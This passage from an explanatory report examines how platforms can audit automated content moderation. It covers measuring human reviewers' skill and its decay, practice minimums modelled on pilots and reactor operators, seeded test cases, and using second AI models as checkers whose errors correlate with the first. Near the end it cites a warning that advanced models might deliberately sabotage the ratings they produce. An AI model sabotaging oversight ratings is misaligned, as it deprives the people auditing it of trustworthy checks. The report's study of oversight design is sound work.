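The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. Half of the curve lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. The lowest 5 percent lies more than 1.645 standard deviations below the middle, so z(0.05) is −1.645. Reviewers who find 50 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms therefore have a d-prime of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. If they find 90 percent at the same false alarm rate, z for detection is about 1.28 and d-prime rises to 2.926, compared with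 0 for somebody who guesses.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d-prime |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 1.645 |
| 79% | 20% | 1.645 |
| 90% | 5% | 2.926 |
| 60% | 0.4% | about 2.9 |

Reviewers who catch 79 percent of wrong removals and wrongly flag 20 percent of correct ones are no better at telling the two apart than reviewers who catch 50 percent and wrongly flag 5 percent. The first group catches more errors only because it is more willing to call a removal wrong.

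For the same reason, d-prime alone can hide deference to the machine. Suppose reviewers find 90 percent of wrongful removals when the software's verdict is hidden and 60 percent when it is shown, while their false alarm rate falls from 5 to 0.4 percent. Their d-prime hardly changes because they can still tell good removals from bad ones, but they have become reluctant to overrule the software and miss four times as many wrongful removals. A company should therefore report the detection and false alarm rates alongside d-prime, since a fall in both when the verdict is shown is a sign of deference.

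Gan and Gan also use the comparison to measure how much a machine's evidence helps people. They square d-prime because, in their model, the squares for independent sources of evidence can be added together. In their example, people find 50 percent of errors alone and 91.1 percent with an automated checker, with a 5 percent false alarm rate in both cases. The square of d-prime rises from 2.71 to 8.96, so the checker adds 6.25. If the checker's own squared d-prime is higher than 6.25 when it is tested alone on the same cases, people may be deferring to it or relying on the same clues. This calculation suits a queue in which software helps reviewers judge all kinds of posts, but it is of little use for a sample made up only of removals, because the software gave the same verdict every time.

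At 18 seconds a post, a test with 100 errors and 100 clean cases takes about an hour and estimates d-prime with a standard error of about 0.25. A team that scored 1.645 could have a true d-prime anywhere from about 1.15 to 2.14, which at a 5 percent false-alarm rate means finding between 31 and 69 percent of errors. Most of this uncertainty comes from the clean cases, because 100 of them produce only about five false alarms. Using 400 clean cases reduces the standard error to 0.16, and these are easy to collect because they are correct removals.

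### Estimating how fast skill fades

To measure a loss of skill, a company has to test reviewers before it automates their work and again at intervals afterwards, each time on new cases. Gan and Gan measure skill as the square of unaided d-prime, minus the same figure for people without the training. They assume that reviewers keep a fixed share of this skill from one period to the next, and that practice and training add to it.

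The company then runs a regression that predicts each score from the previous score and from records of the practice and training in between. The coefficient on the previous score estimates the share of skill that reviewers keep between tests. If the tests are a year apart and the coefficient is 0.66, reviewers keep about 90 percent of their skill each quarter, since 0.9⁴ is about 0.66. Chance errors in the scores pull the coefficient towards zero, which makes skill seem to fade faster than it does. The company can remove this bias by scoring two halves of each test separately and using one half to correct for the chance errors in the other.

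Small losses of skill are hard to detect. A team in Gan and Gan's example loses 0.37 in one period on this scale, but testing one reviewer on 200 cases gives a standard error of about 0.8. Averaging the results of 50 reviewers who each judged different cases would reduce the error to about 0.11, which is probably small enough to detect the loss. Meta reported having only one Maltese reviewer, so it would need far more cases or several years to tell whether that person's skill was declining.

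Posts also change between tests, so a reviewer who has forgotten nothing may still miss this year's slang. Pinterest has a similar problem with the language model it uses to label posts. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company re-runs the model on a fixed set of posts and separately scores it on the newest ones. Human reviewers would remember a fixed set, but a company could test them on unseen cases from an old pool and compare their scores with those on recent posts. Reviewers who did worse only on recent posts would need a briefing on current trends, while those who also did worse on older kinds of posts would need practice.

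Even a clear decline would not prove that automation caused it. In one study, doctors found fewer growths in colonoscopies done without AI after they had begun using it than before, but the study could not rule out changes in effort or in the patients. Gan and Gan suggest giving a tool to teams in random order and testing all the teams throughout. A platform could do this with languages or policy areas it already plans to automate.

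### Hiding test cases in the ordinary queue

Unlike scheduled tests, seeded cases show how reviewers perform when they don't know they are being tested. A company sends posts with settled answers through its normal review process. *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, from TSPA, the professional association for trust and safety staff, calls this "reverse quality sampling." The posts must look exactly like ordinary cases, which is difficult if reviewers normally check a user's history or if the original post involved an emergency that has since passed. The company also has to intercept the reviewer's answer so that nobody bans a real user or calls the police about an old suicide threat.

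Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has for years put seeded test cases in its volunteers' review queues. Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* (the site is unrelated to the company Meta) explains that the software picks posts whose quality the community seems to have settled, such as deleted spam or answers with many upvotes. To test reviewers of suggested edits, the software inserts random words that look plausible at a glance. Reviewers learn at once whether they passed, and those who fail repeatedly can lose their review privileges for several days or longer.

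The scheme has two weaknesses that a moderation company would also face. Votes are an imperfect measure of a post's quality, so the software sometimes fails a careful reviewer for rejecting a popular but bad post. Reviewers can also often identify a test by clicking through to the original post. Stack Exchange tolerates this because it mainly wants to catch people who approve everything without reading, and someone who investigates a post has already read it. A company that wants to measure skill needs harder cases and tests that are more difficult to recognize.

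Pinterest runs a related check using a "golden set" of posts labelled by subject specialists. With each new version of the set, it re-evaluates the human reviewers and language models that label its content. When a policy changes, the specialists relabel the set so that no reviewer or model is marked wrong for applying the new rule. Tian and colleagues look at agreement among reviewers as well as correctness. If reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding and need retraining. If they disagree with each other, the policy may be ambiguous or the training may have failed.

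On adult content, the majority verdict of three Pinterest reviewers caught 4 percentage points more violations than a single reviewer and flagged 2.8 points fewer acceptable posts. The paper reports only differences from a single reviewer, so outsiders cannot tell what share of violations Pinterest's reviewers find or whether that share has changed.

Airports have used the method on a much larger scale. Their software inserts pictures of weapons and other banned items into X-ray images of real bags and records whether the security officer notices. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends pooling many results before judging an officer, using a large library of test items that represents the real threats, and adjusting for the difficulty of each image. Without that adjustment, a content moderator who happened to receive more coded language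 than a colleague would look less able.

The company has to decide how many seeded cases to use. *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes a medical AI team that hides 3 known recordings in every batch of 30. At that rate, a moderator who judged 400 posts a day would complete 200 test cases in a five-day week, but would spend a tenth of their time on them. If one post in a hundred were a test case, the same test would take 50 working days. Frequent test cases can also keep reviewers unusually alert. If one post in ten contains a planted error, reviewers will probably find a larger share of errors than they would among posts left up, where about one in 520 is a real miss. A sensible compromise is to measure skill with a yearly test and attention with a low rate of seeding.

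### How much skill to hold in reserve

A company may rely on its reviewers most when its software fails, for example after a faulty update or when a new conflict changes what people post. Training that starts on that day helps only later. Gan and Gan illustrate the problem with a team that must have a skill level of 1, loses 10 percent of its skill each period and gets no benefit from new training until four periods have passed. If it starts at 1, it falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 before the training counts. To stay at 1 or above, it must start at

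1 / 0.9³ = 1.372

With their example's figure for untrained people, a team that found 90 percent of errors at the start, with 5 percent false alarms, would find only 81 percent by the last decision before the training took effect. To still find 90 percent at that point, it would have to start at about 96 percent.

The loss rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured one for content moderators. The delay is more realistic if a period is a month, because Meta needs a couple of months to train an expert reviewer and would have to recruit one first. The required reserve is smaller if trainees are already being prepared, or if reviewers regain their skill by handling cases during the failure.

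A company also needs enough reviewers. If the invented platform switched off its software, reviewers would need 50,000 hours a day to judge all 10 million posts at 18 seconds each. Checking only the 90,000 removals would take 450 hours, or about 56 people working eight hours each without breaks. Reviewers could therefore realistically take over confirming removals, but not searching for violations.

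### Practice rules for reactor operators and pilots

No large platform appears to have published a minimum amount of unaided practice for its reviewers. Microsoft says it coaches its reviewers continuously and checks their decisions periodically. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases in the CaseLaw moderation system over five rounds, and that moderators now check samples of later cases "at irregular intervals". This keeps some human judgement in the system but doesn't guarantee that any moderator gets regular practice.

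US federal regulations set firm rules for two other professions. The table draws on eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* for operators of nuclear power reactors and eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* for airline pilots.

| | Reactor operators | Airline pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum practice | Seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter | Three takeoffs and landings in 90 days, in the same type of aircraft or an approved simulator |
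| Return after falling short | 40 hours of shift work under supervision | Three supervised takeoffs and landings, one with a simulated engine failure |
| Proof of ability | An operating test every year and a written exam in each training programme of up to two years | On return, a check pilot certifies that the pilot is proficient |

Reactor operators also have to rehearse rare events, which they can do on a simulator. They have to rehearse some of these, such as a loss of coolant, every year. The plant has to keep each operator's exam answers and test results until their next licence renewal. Staff of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator that issues the licences, observe training and follow up the exam results.

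Some evidence supports counting recent practice rather than seniority. Gan and Gan cite a study of 126 randomly chosen airline pilots in which recent flying predicted a precise manual approach better than total flight experience did. They also cite research finding that unused mental skills fade faster than physical ones, so reviewers may need practice at least as much as pilots do.

A practice requirement would achieve little if it counted the wrong kind of practice. The airline rule requires takeoffs and landings but does not specify how much of each the pilot must fly by hand. In 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines to let pilots fly manually more often, but three years later government inspectors found that the regulator was poorly equipped to determine how often they did. A moderation company could make the same mistake by counting every decision a reviewer makes as practice,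 including those made with the software's verdict on the screen.

A rule for moderation might require each reviewer to judge 300 posts a quarter in each policy area without seeing the automated verdict, and to pass an unaided test once a year. Anyone who missed either requirement would work under an experienced colleague before deciding cases alone again. The figure of 300 is a starting guess. Gan and Gan would base the minimum on the detection rate the company needs, so it should rise if test scores fall.

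The audit can supply part of this practice. The samples of removals and posts left up described earlier total 12,000 posts, or 600 for each of 20 reviewers. But each reviewer's share would contain only about five wrongful removals and six missed violations. Reviewers also need difficult cases with settled answers, and they need to see those answers afterwards, because a reviewer who overlooks a coded threat may otherwise never find out.

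Other parts of the reactor-operator model would transfer badly. A reactor's physics stays the same, while a platform may change its policy several times a year, so a returning reviewer needs to learn the new rules as well as regain old skills. Reactor operators also hold individual licences that a regulator can refuse to renew. Many reviewers work for contractors and have no licence, so a platform would have to write the practice minimum into its contracts and make sure it received the test results.

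### Rotation and language teams

Rotating reviewers between the daily queue, appeals and audits gives more people experience of each, so a platform loses less when one of them leaves. But if reviewers move between policy areas too often, they may not become expert in any of them. Keeping each reviewer in two or three areas would probably work best.

Rotating reviewers within a shift addresses fatigue rather than lost skill. The EU lets airport officers inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time, although *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* points out that little is known about how performance changes during a session. A moderation company could find its own limit by comparing how often reviewers catch seeded cases early and late in a shift.

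Small languages with only one or two reviewers need a different arrangement, because those reviewers have nobody to rotate with. INACH's *Overview of the latest transparency reports under the DSA* found this shortage in reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, so the platforms could jointly pay a panel of speakers to judge seeded cases and audit samples every month. The panel would have to learn several sets of rules, and the platforms would need an agreement on user data, but each speaker would get more practice than any one platform could offer.

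### When people cannot cover the work

If reviewers fall below the minimum and no help is available, the company can limit what the software does. Gan and Gan list delaying a decision and suspending a service among the alternatives to a human reserve. On the invented platform, suspending automated removal would prevent 9,000 wrongful removals a day but leave up 81,000 posts that broke the rules. Halting automation completely makes more sense for permanent account bans, which the company could replace with temporary restrictions, than for removing child abuse images or credible threats. For most rules in between, the company could raise the removal threshold or show doubtful posts to fewer people until reviewers caught up.

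Reviewers can also accept more false alarms for a time. In Gan and Gan's example, a team that found 50 percent of errors with 5 percent false alarms would find 79 percent if it accepted 20 percent false alarms. If such a team checked every removal on the invented platform, it would wrongly object to 16,200 correct removals a day instead of 4,050. That is tolerable if an objection leads to a second review, but not if it puts the post straight back up.

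### The costs of keeping people in practice

The practice takes little time. Judging 300 short posts in each of three policy areas would take 4.5 hours a quarter, about 1 percent of a full-time reviewer's hours, although videos would take much longer. The main expense is employing people whom the company would otherwise let go. In Gan and Gan's economic model, better software weakens the incentive to pay for them, so a company that sets their number through its ordinary budgeting may well keep too few.

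Practice also exposes people to harmful material that software could have handled instead. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* reports that 29 percent of surveyed moderators saw distressing content every day. They reported significantly more psychological distress and secondary trauma (symptoms that come from witnessing other people's suffering) than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The weekly and monthly groups scored almost the same as moderators who saw it less often.

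This is mildly encouraging for practice minimums, which would require a few sessions a month rather than daily exposure. But the survey compared only about 130 people and cannot show whether exposure or distress came first, since people who are already distressed may find more posts distressing. The safest course is to keep practice sessions short and use text instead of video where it tests the same skill. The company should also track reviewers' health alongside their scores, as *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* did for 18 months with moderators in a resilience programme. If scores hold steady while distress rises, the company can reduce the practice and check whether reviewers find fewer errors.

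## Using AI models to check AI decisions

Keeping reviewers in practice costs money and exposes them to harmful material. If a model judges posts more accurately, consistently and cheaply than people, there is a serious argument for having a second model do the checking instead. Trained reviewers disagree with each other, get tired and take months to replace. At 18 seconds a post, they would need 60 hours to check the 12,000 posts in the invented platform's audit. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, a freely downloadable model judged about 49 posts a minute, fast enough to finish 12,000 in about four hours. Running the study's 4,000 posts through Google's Gemini 3.5 cost between $26 and $49, so 12,000 similar posts might cost $80 to $150. At that price, a company could check many times more posts and estimate the number of missed violations with much less sampling error.

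Some evidence supports the claim that AI models are more accurate than people. Meta says its newer systems make fewer mistakes than people. On 1,000 random Bluesky posts, Gemini 3.5 found 67 percent of the violations, while Bluesky's own moderation had found 12 percent. But only 55 percent of the posts Gemini flagged broke the rules, while Bluesky's few flags were all correct. The sample contained only about 25 violations, and researchers, not professional moderators, judged which posts broke the rules. In a 2025 test by Levi and colleagues, professional reviewers were more accurate than the models on multilingual videos, particularly in complex cases, though newer models may have closed the gap.

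A model that is more accurate than people overall may still be worse than they are at finding the moderation model's mistakes, which is what an auditor has to do.

### How a second model checks the first

The simplest method is to have a second model judge a sample of the same posts. Staff give it each post, the context and the policy in force, but not the first model's verdict, and then compare the two verdicts. For example, a company could use a model that reads the written policy to check a fast classifier.

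OpenAI has released two models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that apply a written policy to content and that anyone can download. An outside auditor could run them without sending users' posts to another company, though they process only text. OpenAI tested them by supplying several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if the model applied every policy correctly. The larger model was correct 46.3 percent of the time and GPT-5 43.2 percent, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. The scores are low partly because the test is strict. A model that applied each of five policies correctly 86 percent of the time would score about 47 percent if its mistakes on one policy were independent of its mistakes on the others.

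A model built for safety work is not necessarily a better checker. The Bluesky study also tested Shieldstral, a safety model designed to follow any policy a user supplies. It flagged 34 percent of the random posts, and only 7 percent of those flags were correct. The general-purpose model used for comparison flagged about 10 percent, and 22 percent of its flags were correct.

A second model can also search for likely errors for people to review. Gemini flagged about 30 of 1,000 random Bluesky posts, and someone who read only those would have seen about two-thirds of the violations. This is an efficient way to collect missed violations for engineers to study. To estimate how many violations remain, people still have to judge a random sample of the posts that the second model did not flag.

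The third method is to have a model cite the rule behind its verdict, so that an auditor can check whether the rule fits the post and whether an exception applies. Models can invent plausible reasons, so the auditor should treat a citation as a claim to check. Citations may be most useful when two models disagree. In the Bluesky study, Google's Gemma 4 labelled some posts rude that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness, and Qwen more often cited the exceptions to it. A policy team can use this pattern to decide which clauses to clarify, but not to determine which model was right. Two researchers compared the models' decisions. Their agreement across all kinds of dispute was low, with a kappa of 0.27, and they preferred the same decision in only 40 percent of the disputes over rudeness.

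### When both models make the same mistake

Suppose a second model checks all 90,000 daily removals on the invented platform, 9,000 of which are wrong. It repeats 7,000 of the wrongful removals and disputes 1,000 correct ones:

| | Wrongful removals | Correct removals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model agrees | 7,000 | 80,000 | 87,000 |
| Second model disagrees | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Total | 9,000 | 81,000 | 90,000 |

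The models agree on 96.7 percent of removals, although 10 percent of removals are wrong. A company that treated every disagreement as an error would report an error rate of 3.3 percent. If experts then reviewed the 3,000 disputed removals, they would confirm 2,000 errors, and the reported rate would fall to 2.2 percent. The review would move the estimate further from the true rate because the experts would not have checked the removals on which the models agreed.

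The second model judges 91.1 percent of the removals correctly. The out-of-practice auditors described earlier, who find half of the wrongful removals and wrongly object to 5 percent of the correct ones, would judge 90.5 percent correctly. But the auditors would find 4,500 wrongful removals, while the model would find only 2,000. A company that chose its checker by overall accuracy would therefore choose the model and miss more wrongful removals.

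Shared errors also determine how much human work the second model saves. To estimate the error rate to within 1.9 percentage points, people would have to judge 1,000 randomly chosen removals. Sampling agreed and disputed removals separately would reduce that number to about 860, or to about 200 if the second model had disputed 8,000 of the wrongful removals instead of 2,000.

Several studies have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, although none used a platform's moderation decisions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even if different companies had made them. When the researchers used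 one model's answers as the reference standard, less accurate models received inflated scores because shared mistakes counted as correct answers.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on choosing the better of two chatbot responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, if two models each err on 8 percent of items, the second is wrong on about 60 percent of the items the first gets wrong. The invented example is somewhat more pessimistic, because its second model repeats 78 percent of the first model's wrongful removals.

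Adding a third model may not help much. Hossain and colleagues calculate that the three models provided about as much independent evidence as 1.4 models. On a set of safety questions, the three were right 71 percent of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68 percent of the time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single model outperformed a panel. Using a different kind of model doesn't guarantee different errors either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper scoring model, even when the researchers set them to high effort.

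Weaker models may make mistakes that are more independent of those made by stronger models. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of large commercial models and small open ones had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six commercial ones raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90 to 91.5 percent, but GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3 percent on their own. A company should therefore test a possible checker on errors that people have already found in a random sample of the first model's decisions. The share of these errors it catches is more informative than its overall accuracy or who made it.

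### Which kinds of help mislead people

People and AI models appear to share fewer mistakes than two models do. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 difficult items, including deceptive chatbot answers and unsafe plans. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between the errors of two models. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5 percent of items, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78 percent.

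It is hard to know when to trust the AI and when to trust people. One solution is to send people the items on which the AI is least confident. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 AI-written sentences that raters checked for factual accuracy. The AI was right 87.7 percent of the time and individual raters 75.1 percent. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the raters' majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time and the AI 60.5 percent. Using human answers for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent.

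The gain is real, but these figures imply that about 125 of the AI's 236 mistakes were among the 1,638 sentences that no person would have checked. Confident errors can escape moderation auditors in the same way. Confidence is also not always a useful guide. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing between human and model answers, and on average the chosen answers were 0.3 percentage points less accurate than those from the better source alone.

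Jain and colleagues also tested nine kinds of AI help on the low-confidence sentences. The table compares five of them with no help:

| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | More accurate | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
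| Verdict and confidence score | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Giving raters evidence without a verdict was the only kind of help that clearly made them more accurate when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 percent. Using the majority vote of raters with this help for the 280 sentences brought overall accuracy to 91.3 percent.

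Opposing arguments neither misled nor helped raters here. They were more useful in Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts, perhaps because those participants had to choose between several legal provisions.

Offering people alternative answers can still mislead them. Some of Shi and colleagues' raters saw up to three possible answers from Sonnet, each with a short reason, in random order and without confidence scores. On the items Sonnet got wrong when tested alone, human accuracy was 20.6 percent with this help and 36.7 percent without it. Overall accuracy hardly differed, so a company that measured only the average would have missed the problem. Another group received tasks that Google's Gemini had divided into smaller steps, many with answers already filled in. Their overall accuracy was 2 percentage points higher than without help, but on items Gemini got wrong,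 accuracy was 21.8 percent with help and 36.2 percent without it. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that the help caused the differences.

Background information may be especially useful to reviewers who don't know the culture a post comes from. In *LLM-C3MOD* (2025), a study of hate speech, AI-written notes on cultural context raised the accuracy of non-native moderators from 22 to 61 percent. A system that combined these notes, AI screening and human review was right 78 percent of the time, against 71 percent for GPT-4o, and reduced human work by 83.6 percent. Even with the notes, the moderators misjudged nearly two in five posts, so they would be a poor source of reference judgements.

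The help that raters benefit from changes as they gain experience. When Jain and colleagues tested the same pool of raters again later, unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent. Showing raters evidence no longer made a clear difference, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Professional auditors may therefore need less help than these experiments suggest. An audit tool could explain slang or find the relevant exception in the policy without showing a verdict.

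### What the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the platforms want

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, argued in 2020 that the extra automation introduced during the pandemic should be temporary. York and McSherry (2026) accept in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that it has become permanent. They acknowledge that automation can spare reviewers from disturbing material, but say it is too early to know whether it will become more precise.

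The second part makes eight recommendations. EFF wants automation to help human moderators rather than replace them. It also wants people to decide appeals promptly, after users have been able to explain the context. It says companies should disclose when they use automation, assess its effects on human rights, and audit both their own systems and their vendors. The audits should look for bias, especially in languages with little training data, among vulnerable groups and in conflict zones. EFF opposes laws that would force platforms to automate moderation, or that would dictate their technical choices to favour or suppress particular speech.

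EFF does not specify whether people or models should carry out the audits, but one of its examples is a good argument for involving people. It cites research that found errors in labelled data for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, which occurred partly because companies had hired few annotators who spoke those languages. An auditing model trained on the same faulty labels as the moderation model could easily make the same mistakes, and only somebody who knew the language would notice.

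The platforms' best argument is speed, since staff can change a model's written policy at once. OpenAI says models that read a written policy work especially well when a harm is new or changing and there are too few examples to train a classifier. Discord, a chat platform, helped test gpt-oss-safeguard before its release. Meta plans to keep people for evaluation and the riskiest decisions.

The disagreement is therefore mainly about routine decisions and ordinary appeals. The invented platform could afford human review of appeals. Its users file 4,140 a day, and at three minutes each, which allows time to consider the user's explanation, reviewing them would take about 26 people working eight-hour days. Confirming all 90,000 removals with the same care would take more than 560 people, so EFF's demand on appeals is much easier to meet than a general return to human review.

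### Work that still needs people

A model can re-judge large samples of decisions, search for likely errors, group similar cases and find the relevant parts of a policy. It can also show where the policy is unclear, but someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it should mean and explain that choice to users. For example, if one model applies the rule against rudeness and another applies its exception, a third model's vote would decide the label, but the platform would still have to decide whether it wants to allow such posts.

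People also have to supply new reference judgements. The CaseLaw system built by Lu and colleagues classifies a post by comparing it with similar labelled cases. When the policy changes, staff update the labels instead of retraining the model, so the system still needs a source of new labels. OpenAI trained its internal policy-reading model by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgements. Models can propose labels, but if they also supply the final answers, the company is again scoring models against labels that contain their own mistakes. Jain and colleagues add that people will need to keep saying what they want in new situations because human values change. They also warn that more advanced models might deliberately sabotage the ratings they produce.

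Finally, a person must answer for the result, and must be able to stop the system, restore the affected posts and explain the failure to a regulator when an audit finds a serious fault. That person can use a model's findings, but needs colleagues who can check them when the model is unavailable or suspected of error. Gan and Gan illustrate the danger of losing that human skill with a simulated organisation that decides how much practice to pay for. With a very good automated checker, the organisation detects 99.3 percent of errors while the checker works, but it stops paying for routine practice, and its staff detect only 21.5 percent when the checker first fails. With a weaker checker, the organisation detects 86.8 percent in normal operation and 75 percent at the first failure. These figures depend on invented costs and rates of skill loss, but a company could see how its own auditors compare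 by testing them without the model.
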